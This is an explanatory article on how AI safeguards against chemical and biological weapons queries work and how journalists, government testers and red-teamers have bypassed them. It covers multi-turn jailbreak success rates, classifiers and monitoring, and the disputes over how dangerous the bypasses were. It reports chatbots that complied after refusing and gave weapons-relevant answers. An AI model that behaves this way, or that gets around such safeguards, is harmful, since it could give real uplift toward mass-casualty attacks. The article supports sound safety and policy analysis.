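# Bypassing AI Safeguards on Chemical and Biological Weapons Information: The Evidence, and How Developers and Regulators Respond

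## What the safeguards are and what counts as a bypass

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, contain a great deal of scientific knowledge. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on biology questions, and the best models far outscore people with doctorates, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. A small part of that knowledge is relevant to weapons, so the companies that build the most capable models add safeguards. These are any measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, including training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring for suspicious use, and closing accounts. A bypass, which most of the literature calls a jailbreak, is a way of using a model that gets past those safeguards.

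Government testers, journalists and red-teamers have all reported bypasses. Red-teamers are people whom a developer authorises to make its model misbehave so that the developer can fix a weakness before an attacker finds it. Some readers of these reports conclude that nobody can rely on the safeguards, while others answer that a bypass seldom yields anything that would bring an attacker closer to a weapon. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because the word "bypass" covers events that differ widely in seriousness.

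### Why chemical and biological weapons

Governments usually group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN. Anthropic used to do the same, but in its February 2026 risk report it narrowed this part of its analysis to chemical and biological weapons, reasoning that knowledge speeds up their development much more than that of radiological or nuclear weapons. The main obstacle to building a nuclear device is getting the material, which a chatbot cannot supply.

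Anthropic is concerned about individuals or small groups with modest resources who want to kill many people. A capable enough model might give novices something like an expert's ability. Terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons before, though rarely and with limited casualties, and Anthropic concedes that estimates of how much AI changes the odds are very uncertain. But it argues that if an attack could start a pandemic, even a modest rise in its probability adds a lot of expected harm. Anthropic ranks pathogens with pandemic potential above chemical weapons because a chemical attacker would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to kill as many people, which would give the authorities a chance to notice. Even so, developers' safeguards mostly cover chemical and biological weapons together.

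Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it is useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm, so deleting it would also hinder legitimate work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post about one of its most capable models, gives two examples from medicine. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with either kind of work can look much like a request from someone who intends harm, and people who intend harm exploit this by presenting their projects as ordinary research.

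### The layers a request meets

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, listed its members' methods in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) and marked many of them as experimental. Training models to refuse and automatically monitoring requests and answers were the only two kinds of safeguard in every member's published framework at that time. Developers also use several others.

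A developer can check who a user is before the model processes any request. Some companies block users in countries under international sanctions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company runs account-level checks and has trained its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Checks can also expand access, as in trusted access schemes, which give vetted users abilities that the developer blocks for everyone else. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for example, is for selected institutions, and the company reviews their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. People can get around all such checks by stealing or faking an identity. Honest users also lose some privacy, and sanctions lists match the real threats only roughly.

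An input classifier, a smaller AI system, then reads the request and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* gives the example of rules that allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled category under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the company's tests, the first generation of these classifiers cut the success rate of attempted bypasses from 86% to 4.4%. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the system passes the request to a less capable Claude model rather than refusing it outright, and tells the user.

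A request that gets through reaches the main model, which is also trained to refuse dangerous requests. Developers train it on examples of good refusals. They also have people or other AI systems rate its answers, then adjust it towards the answers the raters prefer. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves most of the information in it intact. Anyone able to retrain the model can therefore undo the training, which matters especially for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter. Some developers also try to remove dangerous material from the training data or erase it from the finished model. The forum is cautious about both methods because filtering the data tends to remove useful biology too, a model may infer the missing pieces from what remains, and modest effort can reverse the erasure.

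An output classifier also checks the answer as the model writes it, which catches harmful answers to questions that seemed innocent. OpenAI uses a variant of this check in its GPT-5.6 models, which the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats as highly capable in biology and chemistry. NeuralTrust, a security vendor that summarised the card, describes a monitor for two of the three models that tracks the model's internal activity as it writes and pauses the answer if harmful content seems to be coming. A separate check then determines whether the answer can continue.

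The last layer works after the conversation, sometimes days later. Real-time classifiers have to be fast and use little compute, but offline ones can be larger and can look for patterns across many requests, such as a user repeatedly probing the same forbidden subject. Since the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic has kept all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days to allow this analysis. Anthropic removes users who persistently try to bypass its safeguards, as one of its founders told TIME in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. OpenAI can suspend accounts and in extreme cases contact the police, according to NTI's *Risky Business*, a commentary from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August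 2026.

Developers also fix the weaknesses they find. Anthropic pays outsiders who report universal bypasses. In 2025 it could train a new classifier against a reported weakness in under an hour, though testing took another hour or two and deployment sometimes took days. The forum also counts physical-world controls outside developers' control as safeguards, such as the screening of orders by companies that sell synthetic DNA. It noted in mid-2025 that no law required this screening.

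### Why developers combine them

Each of these layers misses some dangerous requests. Developers stack them so that a later layer may catch what an earlier one missed, an arrangement that security engineers call defence in depth. The forum adds the condition that the layers should fail independently. If three layers each miss one dangerous request in ten and their misses are unrelated, about one in a thousand gets past all three. If all three miss the same requests, perhaps because they were trained on similar examples, one in ten still gets through. Classifiers and trained refusals both rely on language models, so some overlap in what they miss would not be surprising. A check on the user's identity, or a human analyst reading logs a week later, probably fails for different reasons.

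Even a good stack of safeguards will not stop everything. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust against bypasses. Classifiers are AI systems that make mistakes, and they have to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar. A developer can make a classifier very cautious, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. But any setting that leaves the model useful to biologists also leaves borderline cases, and a patient adversary can search among them for a bypass. Automated systems are now good at this kind of search. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human submission on every question it tried against the company's biological weapons classifiers.

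So the company aims only to make the remaining bypasses take enough time and effort that it can notice them before anyone uses them at scale. This makes the later layers more important than they might look, because if the filters only delay misuse, someone has to be watching for bypasses during that delay.

A model can give a dangerous answer without anyone bypassing its safeguards, because sometimes a layer of them is not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's blocking classifiers failed to run on its contractors' traffic for eleven months, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Testers also often ask for the filters to be turned off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI disabled the model's biological filters so that SecureBio, a biosecurity research group,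 could measure the model's capabilities before release. Alarming results from such a test show what the model knows, but they are not evidence about the safeguards an ordinary user would meet.

### Universal, narrow and minor bypasses

A universal bypass works across a wide range of forbidden requests in a field, while a narrow one unlocks only one or a few answers. Definitions of "universal" differ. The AI Security Institute counts any technique that overrides safeguards across a range of harmful categories. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 is worded more strictly, requiring that the user be able to deal with the model as if its safeguards were not present. Anthropic's earlier *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) uses the term "highly effective universal jailbreaks" for those that draw out detailed and accurate information for most questions within one domain. The company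 adds that universality and quality are both matters of degree. Two testers can therefore disagree about whether the same bypass is universal without either being wrong.

The gap between the two kinds can be very wide. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an early version of its classifiers, participants tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. A news story could still have accurately described what any of the other 335 did as a bypass.

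Anthropic worries most about universal bypasses because it assumes that a non-expert attacker would need sustained guidance, with dozens of questions over weeks or months. A trick that unlocks one answer would soon leave such an attacker stuck. The company admits that it has less assurance against threats for which a small amount of guidance would be enough. If such threats turn out to be common, narrow bypasses are more serious than this scheme allows.

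Some bypasses reach nothing dangerous. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block a band of requests that it believes are probably harmless. It calls this band the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. Users experience it as false positives, meaning harmless requests that the system blocks. Someone who gets a question past the classifier may therefore have received only an answer that Anthropic would have allowed if its filter were more precise. Anthropic calls this a minor bypass. It classed the cybersecurity bypass that led the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026 as minor, arguing that weaker models on the market could do the same things.

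The concept is sound, but the developer decides how wide the margin is and where real danger begins, and therefore which bypasses count as minor. A wider margin also creates more opportunities for minor bypasses, because more harmless material is blocked. A strict filter could therefore collect more reported bypasses than a lax one while letting through less of the dangerous material, so the number of bypasses alone is a poor measure of safety. The margin also changes over time. In August 2026 Anthropic revised its biology classifier, and in its tests the number of biology questions that the system handed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

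The industry has no agreed way to grade the severity of a bypass. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity that scores a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. None of these criteria is specific to computers, but a biological version would have to account for laboratory work, which a software attack does not involve.

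### Answered, accurate, useful

A headline about a chatbot giving out weapons instructions may be based on any of three findings: that the model answered, that the answer was accurate, or that it would help someone who could not otherwise succeed. Reports often fail to distinguish these findings, which require quite different evidence.

Most published figures on bypasses measure only whether the model answered, which is easy to establish. The AI Security Institute scores how often a model complies with requests that its developer trained it to refuse. It cautions that compliance "does not capture whether information is accurate or accessible to a novice".

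Judging the accuracy of an answer takes an expert or some standard to compare it with. In its public challenge, Anthropic compared participants' extracted answers with those of a version of the model without safeguards, and counted how many of the same details appeared. On seven of the eight questions, the extracted answers scored lower on average, which the company took as a sign that bypasses often degrade what a model can do. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Anthropic points out, participants moved on as soon as an answer reached the passing mark, so they had no reason to look for a better one. The method also measures agreement with the unguarded model, so a bypassed answer that repeated one of that model's errors would have scored well.

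Usefulness is the hardest to establish because it depends on who is asking and what else they could have found. Researchers call the difference a model makes compared with other available sources "uplift", and they measure it in controlled trials. Anthropic illustrates how much this comparison can matter in its draft scale, using a software flaw from 2021. A bypass that led a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but the same bypass would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. The comparison is less clear for weapons. In its February risk report, Anthropic gives three reasons why strong test results do not translate directly into real help for an attacker: nobody knows how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters (practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to convey in writing),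 and testers have to use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

### What public reports leave out

Readers usually can't settle these questions by checking the original exchange, because it isn't published. Publishing a working bypass would give it to attackers, and publishing the answer would spread whatever the model disclosed. Even reporting that a model is weak in a certain area may attract attackers to it.

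The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, has tried to turn this caution into rules. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information into three tiers. Evaluators should publish general methods, headline results and a study's limitations. They should share detailed accounts of how an attack might unfold only with trusted experts and government agencies. They should keep specific weaknesses among those directly responsible for the model until the developer has fixed them or a set period, such as twelve months, has passed. If a test reveals a weakness that could seriously raise the risk, the forum would generally withhold even the model's name, unless the model is already public.

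The forum acknowledges that openness builds trust in a result and allows other researchers to repeat the work. Without it, an outsider who reads that a bypass was minor or alarming mostly has to trust the source, which is often the developer or a tester with a finding to promote. In its 2025 safeguards report, for example, Anthropic argues that its protections are adequate against the most likely threats, but it keeps the full description of those threats internal. Some of the experts the forum consulted want more disclosure when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because evidence for that claim reveals little sensitive information and outsiders have good reason to check it.

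Even with this caution, a report can state who ran the test, which safeguard layers were on, how many questions the bypass got the model to answer and who judged the answers. The forum's guidelines put most of that information in the public tier.

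## The view that bypasses show the safeguards cannot be relied on

Critics argue that outsiders repeatedly bypass the safeguards on models that AI companies themselves say are dangerous enough to need protection against misuse. In their view, the public therefore depends on safeguards that anyone who keeps trying can get past, and the companies that built them also decide whether they are strong enough. In The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compared the safeguards to "a flimsy wooden fence that is easy to overcome".

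### The companies' own warnings

AI developers have also warned of the danger that concerns the critics. In June 2025 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some successors of the o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level for biology (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI worried that a model might soon give real help to people with little scientific training. When it launched its ChatGPT agent, it applied the safeguards meant for that level. By that autumn Anthropic, Google and xAI had also announced extra protections to keep their models from helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who trained as a biologist, wrote in January 2026 that biology was "by far the area I'm most worried about".

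These statements concede less than critics sometimes suggest. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the document that accompanied the launch, calls the decision precautionary and says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A company that adds safeguards because it can't rule out a danger has not said that the danger is real. But the critics' argument doesn't depend on such an admission, because as long as nobody can rule out the danger, the public is relying on the safeguards to work.

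### Refusals that failed

NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (October 2025) gives the clearest numbers from journalists. Its reporters found one bypass, tried it on several OpenAI models, and obtained hundreds of answers with instructions relating to explosives and to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

| OpenAI model | How people could use it at the time | How often the bypass worked |
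|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | Free download | 243 of 250 attempts (97.2%) |
| o4-mini | An older option in ChatGPT | 93% |
| GPT-5 mini | In ChatGPT, after a user reached the limit for GPT-5 | 49% |
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT's main model | 0 of 20 attempts |

NBC News told OpenAI what it had found. It withheld the details of the bypass from publication because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed it in several of the models.

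The reporters also tried the bypass on the then-current models of four rival companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, asking about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and all of those models declined. So NBC News showed that one bypass worked on some of one company's models, which is much narrower than showing that safeguards in general don't work. A critic can fairly answer that an attacker would not stop at one bypass, since researchers and users have published thousands. The test doesn't show how the rival models would have done against those. It also shows little about GPT-5, because 20 refusals in a row are statistically compatible with a bypass that works as often as one time in seven.

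OpenAI has since moved on to newer models, so the percentages are a poor guide to ChatGPT today. They still apply to the two downloadable models, because nobody can recall the copies. The test does establish that protection was very uneven within a single product. A free user who ran out of GPT-5 messages was automatically switched from a model that refused every time to one that complied about half the time.

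The New York Times got most of its evidence from scientists, who gave its reporters more than a dozen conversations with chatbots, some with models open to the public. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, supplied exchanges with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Another scientist, who asked for anonymity, had obtained 8,000 words of laboratory instructions from Google's Deep Research tool. The reporters also tried one well-known bypass themselves, after which ChatGPT discussed details of a lethal virus. The newspaper described the conversations but withheld specifics that might help an attacker.

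Some of these conversations do not seem to have needed a bypass. In one of Esvelt's, ChatGPT declined a request and then carried out a version of it. This could be worse for the safeguards than anything NBC News found, since an attacker would not need the skill to find a bypass. Or the questions may have fallen in the dual-use area where developers deliberately let models answer. Google took roughly the second position on Esvelt's Gemini conversations, whose content its biologists judged to be harmless and publicly available. Yet Google also said its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" inquiries, including the one that produced the 8,000 words. That suggests the company thought at least some of the answers were a mistake.

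The main weakness of the newspaper's evidence is selection. People worried about chatbots keep the alarming conversations and have no reason to pass on the dull ones, so a dozen transcripts can't show how often a model fails. The article also says that Esvelt has a reputation as something of a Cassandra, and discloses that the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. The transcripts still show that models from three leading companies gave answers that troubled specialists. The NBC News test could not show this because it involved only one bypass and one vulnerable company.

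Safeguards have failed in government tests as well as journalists' tests, and on subjects other than biology. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, November 2026) describes how investigators from the US Government Accountability Office bypassed safeguards on four major platforms in tests about explosives and the power grid.

### What specialists made of the answers

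Other outlets have most eagerly repeated the account of David Relman, a Stanford University microbiologist who has advised the federal government on biological threats. In the summer of 2025 an AI company hired him to test a chatbot before its release, and one evening the chatbot set out a plan for a biological attack. It disturbed Relman by "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", and he was shaken enough to go for a walk. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the company, and he asked The New York Times to withhold the pathogen's name and other details.

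His reaction deserves weight because he knows the field, which is why the company chose him. But he was testing an unreleased product, and the newspaper does not say which protections were running. Developers sometimes switch filters off for such tests, as OpenAI did for SecureBio. The company that chose Relman also added some protections after he reported back, although he considered them insufficient. So his experience shows that a model could produce a plan that alarmed an expert, but we can't tell from it what a member of the public would have got from the finished product.

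Wilkins wrote in *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* that the model gave Relman "viable instructions". That claim is not in the original article, and nobody appears to have tested whether the plan would work.

The New York Times asked seven experts in virology and biosecurity about the conversations it could examine. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the chatbots' proposals "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who once worked in one of the most secure laboratories in the United States, thought some of the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. The anonymous scientist who had used Deep Research said its instructions contained errors but could still have helped a malicious person significantly.

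NBC News asked one specialist, Stef Batalis of Georgetown University, to review ten answers about biological weapons from gpt-oss-120b. To Batalis, individual steps often looked correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and would probably not have worked together as a full set of instructions.

These judgements conflict less than they appear to. Batalis asked whether someone could follow the answers from beginning to end, as a novice would need to, while Kuhn had in mind a trained person who already knows how to do most of the work but lacks an idea or two. They also reviewed answers from different models. Together, their judgements make it hard to dismiss the output as nonsense, but they don't establish whether it would have made an attack more likely to succeed. The companies say it would not have. Outsiders can't check these opinions because neither news organisation published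 the full exchanges.

### The argument from persistence

Critics argue that even if these failures are only occasional, they are enough for a determined person. Amy Chang, who leads AI threat research at the networking and security company Cisco, said in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that real adversaries "won't stop at the first refusal".

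A safeguard that rarely fails in tests may still offer little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If it stops 98 of every 100 attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 35 times has about an even chance of getting through at least once. After 150 tries, the chance is about 95%.

In *Proprietary Problems*, a report Cisco published in May, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single prompts with longer conversations, where the tester could adapt to the model's replies. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and the longer conversations added almost 7,000 attempts across all the models. Single prompts succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model, and longer conversations between 8% and 88%. The success rate rose from about 3% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from 18% to 73% for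 Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's Claude models did comparatively well, but their rates also rose, from 2–4% to 11–16%.

News coverage has wrongly applied the 88% figure to biological weapons. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Cisco's researchers had obtained information about such weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five exchanges. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* summarised that story and put the 88% in its headline. But the number comes from the May report, which covered harmful requests of all kinds, including hate speech and profanity. It is the failure rate of one model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off, which is not one of the three chatbots in the July story. With reasoning switched on, the same model failed 43% of the time. The Next Web gives no success rate for biological weapons and doesn't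 say who judged the answers Cisco obtained.

The May figures also have limits, most of which Conley and Chang acknowledge. They deliberately chose difficult prompts and used the recorded outcomes without rechecking whether each attempt had succeeded. Results ranged from under 4% for bomb threats to 61% for murder, with so few attempts on each subject that the rate for any one model and topic is very unreliable. Against all three Amazon models, the longer conversations succeeded less often than single prompts did. Extra turns can't reduce an attacker's chance of success, so the two tests probably differed in difficulty as well as length, and the gap between them is an imperfect measure of the effect of persistence.

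More important for chemical and biological weapons, the report describes how the underlying models behave without the content filters of a finished product. For biology, developers rely on those filters more than on any other safeguard. Cisco also has a commercial interest, since its summary concludes that protection has to "move outside the model" and then points readers to its product for doing so. Buyers should be wary of the sales pitch, but the conclusion is reasonable, and developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI had already acted on it by surrounding their models with classifiers and monitoring. The May report is therefore good evidence that trained refusal alone fails under pressure, but poor evidence about the full set of safeguards. The July result is more relevant because it concerned biology and named products, but too few details are public to rely on it heavily.

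Few dispute Chang's broader claim that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user, and Anthropic says much the same. The disagreement is about what happens to the user before an attempt succeeds. The arithmetic above assumes that attempts carry no risk for the user, but each one gives the developer a chance to notice. If every attempt had a 2% chance of success and a 5% chance of losing the account, the attacker would succeed before losing the account less than a third of the time. Those numbers are invented, and an attacker can open another account, but the example shows how much depends on monitoring, which none of these tests measured. The record from real use is mixed. OpenAI banned users who had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, but experts judged some of the answers those users had received to be dangerously accurate. A model that someone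 has downloaded has no such monitoring, so the critics' arithmetic applies in full.

### Companies as their own judges

OpenAI put o4-mini through what it called its "most rigorous safety program" before releasing the model in April 2025. Six months later, the NBC News bypass worked on it 93% of the time. Sarah Meyers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for more accountability in AI, concluded that "companies can't be left to do their own homework". Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that tracks the companies' safety measures, praised the developers that take precautions but wanted an independent regulator, because he expected a less careful company to release an equally powerful model eventually.

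The same complaint comes up even when a safeguard works. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. In the commentary *Anthropic report*, the physician Céline Gounder (2026) pointed out that the company had blocked this use voluntarily and that no legal guardrails backed its decision.

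The companies allow some outside scrutiny, but they largely set the terms. One of them hired Relman, and NBC News sent OpenAI its findings after the company had publicly asked for reports of weaknesses. Relman thinks the protections his client added were inadequate, but he can't say which chatbot he tested, so no other researcher can check whether he is right. His case clearly illustrates the last step in the critics' argument, and unlike the success rates, it doesn't depend on a sample or on a model that has since gone out of date.

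A fair test of this view would have outside specialists question a finished product with every layer running, including account monitoring. They would pursue biological and chemical questions for weeks, as a serious attacker would, and have the right to publish how many attempts they made, how much they obtained and how soon the company noticed, whatever the result. If the company regularly caught them before they had anything useful, the safeguards would be working even though some bypasses succeeded. If they usually finished without being stopped, Nelson's description would be about right.

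## The view that a bypass seldom amounts to a serious danger

People who think a bypass is seldom a serious danger accept that outsiders can get past the safeguards, and many expect this to remain true, but they doubt that the resulting answers bring anyone much closer to a weapon. History gives this view some support. The world has seen only a few dozen biological attacks since 1970, all fairly small, and most experts still think a major catastrophe is unlikely, according to The New York Times.

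Those who hold this view argue that much of the information is already public, that text does not supply skill or materials, that a bypass of one layer may still be stopped by another, and that most bypasses are narrow. These arguments vary in strength, and companies often use several in a single reply.

### How the companies replied

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all told The New York Times that the conversations its reporters had collected were not detailed enough to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, Anthropic's head of trust, safety policy and enforcement, saw "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and "giving someone what they'd need to act". She was responding to Kevin Esvelt's opinion that a biologist could fairly easily turn one of Claude's answers to harmful use. She accepted that AI poses risks, and said Anthropic knowingly refuses some harmless biology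 requests as a precaution.

OpenAI's spokesperson said that one exchange, in which ChatGPT carried out a version of a request it had just declined, did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". She was discussing only that exchange, but Wilkins presented her remark as a judgment on expert stress testing in general. That would be a much bolder claim, and an odd one from a company that brings in outside experts to test its models.

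The newspaper reports no test supporting either company's statement, so readers can only weigh the opinions of the companies' experts against those of Esvelt and several of the newspaper's reviewers.

### Information that is already public

An early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists held that "much, if not all" of the dual-use knowledge in chatbots was available to anyone with above-average search skills. The forum post *Propaganda or Science* similarly argued that a model adds to the danger only if both people can't easily get the same information elsewhere and a lack of information is what stops them from making a weapon. As late as October 2024, MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, rated chatbots no better than ordinary web searches in some circumstances.

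OpenAI made this argument after police in India arrested a physician in 2025 and accused him of preparing a toxin attack for the Islamic State group. He had consulted ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI's spokesperson said that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information already accessible online.

Some of the argument's strongest opponents work for AI companies. In July 2025, Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the sceptics' position "may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today" (Fortune, 2025). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei denies that it was ever true. He says that search engines never supplied certain key steps or much of the practical know-how, and that by the end of 2023 models were adding to what a search could provide on some steps.

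Even where every fact is public, someone still has to find the facts, discard the wrong ones and put the rest in order. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, questioned a popular chatbot site and compared its answers with the scientific literature. The answers broadly matched published knowledge but fell short of complete instructions. Alexe still thought they were accurate enough to matter to someone with training and laboratory access, and saw the danger in legitimate knowledge being gathered in one place. This was one person's assessment of one site, and it did not measure how much the answers would help.

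The public-information argument therefore works well for single facts but poorly for plans. A model adds almost nothing by repeating a textbook paragraph, but it removes a real obstacle if it reduces months of reading to an afternoon, even if every sentence has a published source. Google defended Esvelt's Gemini conversations by saying that the information was publicly available and not harmful. Those are two claims, and each needs its own evidence.

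### The distance from instructions to a weapon

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, makes the best case for the importance of skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a written protocol holds only what its writers could put into words. Soviet factories that received extensive protocols and samples for two biological weapons could not produce them until the original designers came to help, and one of the weapons took five years. A novice following a chatbot has no such experts to help and can't tell when its advice is wrong. Producing an agent is also only an early stage, and each later stage calls for different skills.

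Failed plots fit this account. Alexe cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents since the late 1970s involving one toxin that extremists favour. None caused mass casualties, generally because the preparations were crude. The physician in India had medical training and used the chatbot, but he had not succeeded when police stopped him.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) respond that treating tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry while building a bomb, and they argue that models can put into words much of what such a project needs. In their tests, three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a demanding virology task. But the tests consisted of conversations, so they can't show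 that a novice would have succeeded in a laboratory, which is the point Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disputes.

Amodei replies that a model, unlike a written protocol, could answer questions, guide someone through a process over weeks or months, and help fix what went wrong, much as technical support does. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has considered this and thinks that a user without basic skills could neither judge the advice nor adapt it to local conditions. However, her main examples are state programmes producing weapons in factories, and a small group might settle for far less.

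Her argument is also weaker for people who already have the skills. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared an amateur making a virus to an amateur taking apart and reassembling a Swiss watch, but he worried about experienced people using AI.

Materials may be easier to get than the argument assumes. Amodei cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 36 of 38 suppliers of synthetic DNA filled an order containing the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make suppliers screen their orders, which would strengthen one of the physical obstacles their companies rely on to make bypasses tolerable. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published the letter as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and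 Recordkeeping* (2026).

### A bypass that meets another layer

Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker known for bypassing AI models' safeguards said they had bypassed its restrictions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's response that the hacker had overcome only the model's own refusals, and that the separate classifiers guarding against the worst risks were still working. Anthropic added that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information from public sources. It also said it had reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got past the classifiers to obtain dangerous material.

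This is a good example of how stacked safeguards should work. A screenshot of a model saying something alarming may show only that one layer failed. Anthropic's reply also defined a true bypass in a way that favours the company, as one that defeats the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with something like a biological weapon. If only dangerous bypasses count, the rest are harmless by definition, and we learn nothing from finding that few of them are dangerous. Anthropic also decides which help is meaningful.

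Real use provides some evidence too. Anthropic said in its September 2026 misuse report that it had blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more harmful (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). The company described its published cases as notable rather than typical. Their bias is opposite to that of the New York Times transcripts, because a company can describe only the misuse it has noticed.

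The later layers can also act too late. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some users received step-by-step guides before OpenAI banned them for asking about poisons and biological weapons. Employees thought a high-school biology student could follow the guides. OpenAI replied that it could detect threats quickly and pass users' details to the police when the danger was real, according to the Russian-language article *ChatGPT и биооружие*. The Decoder reports that OpenAI did not tell the authorities about any of these cases, though the law did not require it to.

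Handing a blocked request to an older model carries a similar risk. When reporters from The New York Times asked Claude about a threat to agriculture, it refused and suggested that they continue with an earlier version. Sanderford said this was intentional because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. But the earlier version discussed the threat in detail.

### Why narrow bypasses may matter less

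Anthropic expects a narrow bypass to leave a novice stuck, and a hypothetical example shows why. If an attacker needs thirty answers and has a 90% chance of getting each, the chance of getting all thirty is only about 4%. This fits the pattern of Anthropic's public challenge, in which very few participants got past every question.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity. The company said that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal bypass of the model's cybersecurity safeguards, though it expected someone to find one eventually.

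An attacker who needs fewer answers is more likely to get them all. With the same chance of getting each answer, someone who needs two obtains both 81% of the time, and a trained biologist with a single gap in a plan may need only one. Attackers can also try again, or use a different bypass for the remaining questions. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity allows for this by letting assessors raise the rating of a narrow bypass if one answer is dangerous enough or if the bypass becomes worse when combined with others.

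Knowing that most bypasses are narrow also doesn't help much, because an attacker will look for the best one available. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal bypass for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

### Why companies block answers they call harmless

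The companies' precautions are in some tension with their reassurances. Amodei says the classifiers account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some of Anthropic's models. Barak defended OpenAI's precautions for ChatGPT agent, saying that a release without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

A company can consistently believe that a particular answer is harmless and still block most of the subject, because it can't predict which answer will be the harmful exception. But a company that blocks a subject for this reason shouldn't treat a dozen harmless transcripts as proof that bypasses are safe.

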